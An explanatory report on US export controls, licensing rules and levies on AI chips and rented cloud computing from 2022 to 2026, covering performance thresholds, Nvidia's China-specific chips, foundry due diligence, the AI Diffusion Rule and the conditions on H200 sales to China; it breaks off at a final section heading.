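# Export controls and levies on AI chips and cloud computing

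## What are AI chips and cloud compute, and why regulate them at the point of transfer?

Export controls on AI chips require a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain chips to certain countries or customers. The United States has used them since October 2022 to limit China's access to the hardware behind modern artificial intelligence. In 2026 it added a 25 percent charge on some chips bound for China and a license requirement aimed at data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These are all point-of-transfer regulations, meaning that they apply when a chip, a service or a file passes from one party or country to another and mostly do not regulate what the recipient does afterward.

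### Training, running and renting

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the user's input by those numbers, billions of times. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can do many of them at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI chip as a processor specialized for this massively parallel arithmetic, and gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The "H100-equivalent", the amount one H100 supplies, has become a unit of computing power. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

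Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training creates the model's weights. The chips process enormous amounts of text or images and repeatedly adjust these numbers to improve the model's predictions. For a leading model, this takes thousands of tightly connected chips weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. In ABC News' *Nvidia rivals focus on building a different kind of chip*, Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called inference the "lighter weight" job. Each answer takes less computing than training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users runs inference all day, so the total is large.

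Customers can use AI chips without owning them. Large cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and cloud companies rent capacity out. The renter sends code and data over the internet to chips in a data center and gets the results back. Lawyers call this remote access, and it fits badly into a system built around shipments because the hardware doesn't move. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, used to advise that its rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's client alert, treats the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from that advice.

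### Why hardware attracts regulators

A state that wants to influence who builds powerful AI could try to regulate data, algorithms or the models themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power instead. It is detectable, because a training run needs a building that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from a particular buyer. It is also quantifiable, because operations can be counted and are a rough proxy for what a model can do. An algorithm is much harder to detect, withhold or measure, and an engineer can carry one across a border in their head.

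The supply chain is also very narrow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia and AMD send their designs to be manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan, whose factories depend on lithography machines, which print tiny patterns onto silicon. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light and are made only by ASML of the Netherlands. A government with leverage over these few firms can regulate AI chips without having to find every data center that uses them.

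US control over the supply chain is imperfect, partly because neither TSMC nor ASML is American. The United States has had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment, and to claim authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad. Even with few suppliers, a determined customer can buy through intermediaries. Huawei used design firms this way to get TSMC to manufacture its Ascend AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

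Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check where a chip is and who is using it after the sale, but the controls themselves do not provide that ability. This largely explains why regulators concentrate on the transfer, when there is an invoice, a declared buyer and an identifiable seller with a business to lose. A year later, the chip may have another owner and be in another country, in a building the seller has never seen.

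### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the US president authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the act through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their basic structure is fairly simple, although people compare them to the US tax code, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts from a few facts about the transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For example, a seller might want to ship a crate of Nvidia H200s, which are strong chips but no longer the company's best, to a buyer in Shenzhen.

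The seller first checks whether the EAR apply. They cover US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a small share of controlled US content. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover goods made abroad with US technology, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from it. This lets Washington control a chip shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to firms of any nationality that used US tools to produce chips for Huawei. Publicly available software mostly falls outside the EAR, which matters for AI models that anyone may download.

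The seller next classifies the chip by looking for its entry on the Commerce Control List, which lists advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the servers containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends on a performance score. Goods with no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99, which BIS associates with low-technology consumer goods and which often needs no license. The seller can classify the goods itself or ask BIS for a ruling, but a classification mistake does not excuse shipping without a required license.

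Whether a license is required also depends on the destination. For most goods, the seller checks the classification against a chart of countries, where an X means that a license requirement applies. For AI chips, the most important group is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way. A Chinese company could easily get around a rule based only on location by opening a subsidiary elsewhere, so since November 2023 the requirement has applied to companies headquartered in D:5 countries wherever they operate. Industry had begun to doubt whether this was still the case, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it was, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms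 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The seller must also consider who the buyer is and how it plans to use the product. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to send them controlled items. The list may not cover a business that a listed company sells. Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with US suppliers. Some of the seller's duties also depend on what it "knows" about the end use, and the Congressional Research Service observes that this standard limits a firm's liability for where its products end up.

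If a license requirement applies and no exception removes it, the seller files an application and BIS decides. The review policy can matter more than the requirement itself. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows strong reasons, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, the application has a real chance of approval. The H200 moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, so the buyer in Shenzhen may receive its shipment.

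Sellers who skip these steps risk prison, fines and loss of their right to export, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In July 2025, Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties for selling its tools from 2015 to 2021 to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Penalties imposed four years after the last sale may well deter other companies, but they do not recover the software.

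### A license, a levy and a rule inside the firm

Suppose a company wants to supply an AI developer headquartered in Hangzhou with the computing power of 1,000 H200 chips. It could sell the developer the chips, or it could install them in a data center in Japan and rent the developer access to them.

A government can ban the deal or require a license for it. The sale needs a license. Since November 2026, chips destined for the Japanese data center have needed one too, because a new rule sets a threshold of 12 million points of processing performance for this kind of customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Each H200 has about 16,000 points, so the threshold is about 750 chips, and 1,000 chips total 16 million points. Neither license would be needed if the developer were from France instead of Hangzhou.

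A government can also impose a transfer levy, a payment to the state that falls due because an item is sold or shipped. H200s bound for China must first pass through the United States for testing, and the importer pays 25 percent of their value on entry. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, a shipment of 1,000 chips is worth $30 million, and the importer pays $7.5 million. No levy would be due on the rental, because chips that go straight from Taiwan to Japan never enter the United States. Once the seller has its license and the importer has paid, the developer gets its computing power.

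The remaining option is to leave the deal alone and regulate what happens inside the firm that develops the model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, who must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. At full theoretical speed, 1,000 H200s perform about 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach that threshold in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that speed, so reaching it would take nine or ten months. If the developer then offered the model in Europe, the same duties would apply whether it had bought, rented or built the chips.

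These instruments can fail in different ways. Smugglers can evade the license, and developers can evade the European rule by misreporting their training runs. Ansari notes that no government has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. The levy is harder to describe as failing, because it is designed to let the chips through. Whether it counts as a control depends on what the government is trying to achieve.

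### What governments want from the controls

US officials most often cite a military aim. When BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, it said they targeted China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". This concern stems from China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to turn commercial technology to military use. The Congressional Research Service also records a broader aim of preserving the US lead in chips and AI and slowing China's progress.

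Other aims have changed over time. Human rights figure mainly in related controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China* links tighter scrutiny of surveillance equipment to China's abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Safety was an aim of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule offered large clusters of chips to countries and organizations that accepted safety and security conditions, while keeping advanced AI from malicious actors. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. Revenue became an aim in August 2025, when the government agreed to allow sales of two weaker chips to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

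Some of these aims conflict. A levy raises money only if chips are sold, so a government that wants the revenue has a reason to permit sales that the military argument counts against. Trade bargaining adds to the conflict. In July 2025 BIS lifted license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, and some former officials objected that Washington had previously refused to trade away security decisions on such terms. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) commits itself in a single sentence to both "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten the country.

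Some argue that selling American chips to China protects the US lead, because Chinese companies that can buy them will come to rely on them and have less reason to build their own. Critics answer that the sales fill the gap that holds China back. The timeline partly supports the critics. In 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, China adopted the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The controls therefore cannot have given Beijing the idea, though they may have made it more urgent.

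### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the rules to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and extends them to overseas companies with Chinese headquarters.
- **January to May 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announces, days before companies have to comply, that it will not enforce it.
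- **August 2025:** BIS approves Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 for China, with 15 percent of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent payment.
- **January 2026:** BIS adopts case-by-case review for H200-class chips in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and a presidential proclamation imposes the 25 percent as an import tariff.
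- **November 2026:** The rule on rented computing power takes effect on November 19, the date in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **December 2026:** Congressional leaders agree to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defense bill. Nvidia has by then stopped selling H200s to China, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports.

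## Which chips need a license?

The H200s in the Shenzhen example need a license because they score above a threshold in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. AI chips vary continuously in performance, so any threshold separates products that are nearly alike. BIS has changed the test several times since October 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips for China that scored just below the threshold.

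### How BIS scores a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip's basic step, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, counts as two operations, according to the National Law Review's (2026) guide to the November 2026 rule. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale.

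The score is a theoretical peak. The first version of the test, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), used the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, with every processing unit busy at once. Classifying a chip without having to run it saves time and money, but the result is only as reliable as the claimed rate.

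BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon die in square millimeters. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, has a die of the same size but performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9.

The density test is meant to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. Suppose a designer cut the H100 into four equal pieces and sold them separately. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, under the main threshold of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The current rules control chips of that density if their TPP is 1,600 or more, so the designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get below the limit.

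### Two tests and the chips built to pass them

Under the October 2022 test, a chip needed a license only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and reach a processing score of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which scores exactly 4,800. The data-exchange condition was aimed at training, in which chips constantly pass results to one another and slow links leave processors idle.

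Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until the H100, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. To sell it in China without a license, Nvidia only had to bring it below one of the two thresholds. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the processing power the same and sold the chip as the A800. It then slowed the links on the H100, which run at 900 gigabytes a second, and sold that version as the H800. Chinese customers could therefore buy the full processing power of the best AI chip on the market without a US license, a year after the US introduced controls to prevent this.

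BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on link speed. It also replaced the old processing score, which companies had complained they could calculate in several ways, with TPP. The new test has two tiers:

- **3A090.a**, the stricter tier, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
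- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS let sellers ship lower-tier chips to China without a license if they notified the agency and waited 25 days for objections. It excluded chips from the controls entirely if they were not designed or marketed for data centers and had a TPP below 4,800. Otherwise, ordinary consumer products would have come under the controls as they improved.

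The A800 and H800 both failed the new test on TPP alone. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Two smaller Nvidia chips for China came similarly close to other thresholds. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Controlled by 2022 test? | Controlled by 2023 test? |
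|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia kept making chips that fell below all the lines because it could sell them to China without a license and in any quantity, while license applications for a data-center chip above the main line faced a presumption of denial. This was legal, and Nvidia could make a compliant version by disabling part of a chip it had already designed. BIS could respond by changing the test, but that took about a year for the A800, and Chinese customers kept the chips they had bought in the meantime.

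### What the score leaves out

The table also shows that the H20 has faster memory than the H100. TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip generating text often spends more time waiting for data, because it has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights once and can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and can produce at most 57 tokens a second, even though its TPP is 85 percent lower.

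The advantage shrinks when a server answers many users with a single pass through the weights, because arithmetic becomes the limit again as their number grows. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic. The H20 was therefore much weaker for training a new model than for running a finished one, and a single number cannot capture both. Similarly, the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200 reads its memory 43 percent faster.

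In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as 3A090.c. Leading AI chips use HBM, which is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of area. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold. Memory makers therefore had no existing HBM product just below the threshold to sell instead.

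The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) affects Chinese chip designers as well as Chinese buyers of American chips. A company such as Huawei can design its own processor, but it still needs HBM, nearly all of which came from two South Korean firms and one American one. The rule had an obvious gap, because memory already packaged with a processor counts as part of the processor. Nvidia could therefore still ship H20s to China with 96 gigabytes of HBM in each.

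The government closed that gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a license for China, rather than by adding a new threshold to the published rules. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. An individual notice like this is fast and hard to design around, but other companies cannot look it up in the regulations. Nvidia also had to write off billions of dollars in H20 stock and orders that had been lawful when it made them.

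BIS added memory bandwidth to its published test for finished chips in January 2026, when it switched to case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The bandwidth figure covers every connection between the processor and its working memory, except any already counted as link speed, so a designer cannot leave out memory by attaching it in an unusual way. A chip below both limits still needs a license, because the limits only affect how BIS reviews the application.

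BIS appears to have set the ceiling to fit existing products. Its two examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a percent under the limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far over it at 36,000. This time a company would gain little by designing a special chip for China. BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States, and it ties how many of each chip a company may export to how many it has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

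The January rule sets no limit on link speed, though applicants must report it, along with memory capacity and peak power use. A buyer could also link many weaker chips. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100, and Nvidia left their links at full speed, so thousands could work together. Such a cluster costs more to build and uses more electricity, which a well-funded company or a government might accept. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked industry about a technical solution, in which chips would work together in groups of, say, 256 but could exchange data only slowly with anything outside the group. These chips would be useful for small and medium-sized jobs but not for training the largest models, and BIS suggested that it might exempt them. The January ceiling includes no such exemption. Instead, BIS has begun to count chips in bulk, through the export allowance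 and the threshold for rented computing power.

### The foundry problem

A threshold based on performance works only if the company shipping the chip knows how well it performs. Nvidia knows this about its own products, but a foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies, may have to rely on what the customer tells it. Huawei exploited this by using other design firms to get its Ascend chips made at TSMC.

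In a rule on foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described several ways a customer can mislead a foundry. The simplest is to understate the chip's performance. The foundry's contract may forbid it to examine the design file, and even with the file, performance is hard to work out. A customer can also order a die with modest performance and send it to a separate packaging company, which combines it with other parts into a product above the threshold, so the foundry never sees the finished chip.

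In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a warning sign to help them identify controlled chips. If a chip would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing), the foundry was to treat it as probably controlled and investigate. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the performance threshold. The warning sign did not cover these chips, so a dishonest customer could avoid triggering it by keeping a design under 50 billion transistors.

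Since the January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter tier, unless someone shows otherwise. The foundry knows which process it is using, so the customer cannot lie about the process. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes how to overcome the presumption. A trusted designer can attest that the chip's TPP and density are too low for 3A090.a. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, can instead attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and so can an approved packaging company. The limit is higher, starting at 35 billion, if the package contains no HBM. Splitting a large chip into several smaller dies does not lower the count, because it covers the whole package.

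Much therefore depends on which companies BIS trusts. It began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block, and a list of 24 approved packaging companies. Designers based in Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries can count as "authorized" without being on the list, as long as they have no parent company from China or another D:5 country and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. The foundry has to fill in a questionnaire about each designer, including whether anybody seems to be paying too much. This status was meant to be temporary. Designers that wanted to keep it originally had until April 13, 2026, to apply for the approved list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December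 31, 2026. An applicant then remains authorized for 180 days while BIS considers the application.

The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries that BIS considers risky. According to the National Law Review, transistor counts from foundries and packaging companies are no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Singapore, Malaysia, or one of many other countries. The designer must generally be approved or authorized. The rule also requires a foundry to get a license to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

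The change could affect far more than AI chips. A Chinese company that designs a phone processor with 20 billion transistors and has it made in Taiwan would seem to need a license, even though nobody would use the chip to train a large model. Until November, the foundry could count the transistors, attest to the number and ship the chip. It no longer can, and the company cannot join the approved list because BIS excludes firms with headquarters in D:5 countries. BIS evidently prefers requiring licenses for such chips to relying on attestations about designers it does not trust. The case for the change is stronger for small, unknown design firms, which resemble the ones Huawei used, than for an established phone maker whose processors anyone can buy and take apart.

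### Should the threshold move?

The main threshold in 3A090 has been a TPP of 4,800 since 2022, while chips have kept improving. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, more than 11 times the threshold. To some extent, supporters of the controls want this, because a fixed threshold holds China to the same level while everyone else advances. But Chinese chips are improving too. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip of 2025, has a TPP of roughly 12,000. If China can make such chips itself, refusing to sell it American ones of the same quality might achieve little except lost sales.

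In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold". The United States would allow exports of chips at most slightly better than those China can mass-produce, and the limit would rise as Chinese production improved. American companies could then compete for Chinese customers without giving them a large technical advantage. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, expressed a similar general idea when he announced the January 2026 policy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), he said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". But the ceiling he announced has no formula for adjusting it, and BIS based it on two American products.

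A moving threshold would still need a measure. If BIS used TPP, it would allow the H20, which is far weaker than the Ascend 910C on that measure. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,200. The H200 has about a third more TPP than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is "slightly better". Someone would also have to decide when China can mass-produce a chip, using information that Chinese companies have reasons to hide or exaggerate. Nvidia would benefit from a high estimate of China's capabilities because it could then sell better chips.

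Companies also need to plan. Chips take years to develop, and foundries have to know in advance whether they may ship a wafer, so fixed thresholds serve them better, even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. One compromise would be to keep fixed thresholds for deciding which chips need a license, but revise the standard for granting one on announced dates. Foundries could then keep using process sizes and transistor counts, while BIS took Chinese progress into account when it reviewed applications.

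The strongest objection to a moving threshold is that it ignores quantity. The threshold compares the best Chinese chip with the best American chip on offer, but China may be able to make good chips but not enough of them. If factory output limits Chinese developers, as it may limit Huawei, a million imported chips of equal quality would still add a great deal of computing power. The threshold would let them all through unless BIS also limited the number.

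## Who gets a license, and for how many chips?

For chips that score above the threshold, BIS can use licensing to ration sales by country, by buyer, or by number of chips. Rationing by country means, for example, that a buyer in Shenzhen needs a license and a buyer in Tokyo does not. In the first years of the chip controls, BIS paid little attention to numbers, because a presumption of denial keeps the permitted number close to zero. Numbers began to matter when the government wanted to allow limited sales, which the Biden administration tried with most of the world in January 2025 and the Trump administration tried with China a year later.

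### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, a company needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, mainly those under arms embargoes and most of those in the Middle East. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it by different amounts for three groups of countries.

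The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, formed the top group. Companies based there could buy chips for use in those countries without a numerical limit. The D:5 countries and Macau formed the bottom group, which still faced a presumption of denial. More than 100 countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, fell in between. BIS would license chips for each of these countries up to a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

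A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and those chips did not count toward the national cap. This exemption spared universities and ordinary businesses a long wait for permission, but it also weakened the cap. Thirty buyers in one country who each used the full exemption could have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's cap for all three years. Someone trying to collect chips for China would therefore have had a reason to set up many companies.

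A single large data center can hold more than 50,000 chips, so the caps would have stopped big cloud companies from building in much of the world. BIS therefore offered approved status to data center operators that met security conditions. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get "universal" status, which let it build in most countries without a license for each shipment and without using up the national caps. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power inside the top group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

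An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance. Placing 70,000 in India, for example, would exceed the national cap for all of India's unapproved buyers combined. An Indian company could apply only for "national" status, which came with a separate limit for each company in each country, rising every quarter to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The rule was therefore more generous to American cloud companies abroad than to the local companies competing with them.

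### Objections and repeal

The rule was meant to keep the inputs for advanced AI away from adversaries and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The earlier controls did little to stop a country from importing far more chips than it needed and passing some on, or renting them to Chinese developers. A national cap limits how much computing power can leak this way, even if nobody catches the smugglers. The location limits had a longer-term purpose. If most of the world's AI computing power sits in a few friendly countries, their governments can set conditions on its use, and cheap energy or subsidies elsewhere cannot easily draw it away.

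Countries in the middle group disliked being there. The rule put ten European Union members in the top group and left out the other 17, although chips can move freely within the EU's single market. A European Commission spokesman said the rule would have damaged US relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD argued that countries facing a limit would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on American AI.

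The argument that limits push countries toward Chinese suppliers is weaker than it sounds for 2025, because Huawei may not have been making enough chips even for customers at home. But data centers take years to plan, so a government choosing a supplier for 2030 could reasonably care more about whether Washington might change the limit than about what Huawei could ship in 2025.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and promised a simpler one. It did not repeal the rule, which would have required a formal rulemaking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Exporters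 were therefore relying on a press release for permission to ignore it. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had replied that it was only describing how it planned to use its discretion.

The promised replacement took a long time. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The formal rescission came only with the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Nobody had to comply with the caps, so there is no evidence on whether they would have reduced smuggling or pushed customers toward Huawei.

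The November rule brought back some rationing by country. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licenses, and The Vanguard USA reports that BIS saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five. Companies with US headquarters can still ship to their own facilities there if they report to BIS. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law firm commentary in The Legal 500, takes its title from the new rule's resemblance to the Biden rule. But the new rule has no national caps. Poland and India can now import as many chips as they can pay for, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or for a data center that rents such companies large amounts of computing power.

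### The conditions for selling H200s to China

China had no allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS gave it one in January 2026 by switching to case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200. An application gets this review only if the exporter makes a set of certifications. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

The total processing performance of a given product that a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may send 500,000 to China. The limit rises with American sales and isn't based on a judgment about how much computing power China could have without endangering the United States. Once American customers have moved on to newer products, the limit for the older one almost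 stops growing.

The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order, and that factory capacity needed for American orders will not go to chips for China. This is hard to check. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so when its factories are full, almost any wafer used for China could have been used for an American customer. Whether this counts as "diverting" capacity depends on what Nvidia would otherwise have ordered, which Nvidia knows much better than BIS does.

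An independent laboratory with US headquarters and no stake in the sale must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can test a sample that it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Testing should stop an exporter from passing off a stronger chip as an H200, but it doesn't show who will use the chips.

BIS relies on what the buyer tells the exporter about who will use the chips and how. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, describe the physical security at the site, and pass on the buyer's procedures for checking its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places, or whose parent companies are based there. The buyer must also accept limits on passing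 on model weights trained with the chips. These conditions still apply after the chips are transferred, but they work only if Chinese companies report honestly on one another to an American supplier. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which suggests that it did not expect exporters to investigate in much depth.

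Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If Tencent wants H200s for a data center in Shenzhen, BIS will consider the application on its merits, but an application for the same chips in Tencent's Frankfurt data center faces a presumption of denial. This seems backward, since US officials could more easily inspect a building in Germany. It may be because the policy was written for a particular deal, in which the chips pass through the United States and the importer pays the 25 percent charge on the way.

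Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Neither could say then how many chips the policy would involve, because the rule set a ratio and BIS keeps license applications confidential.

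### Requested, approved and shipped

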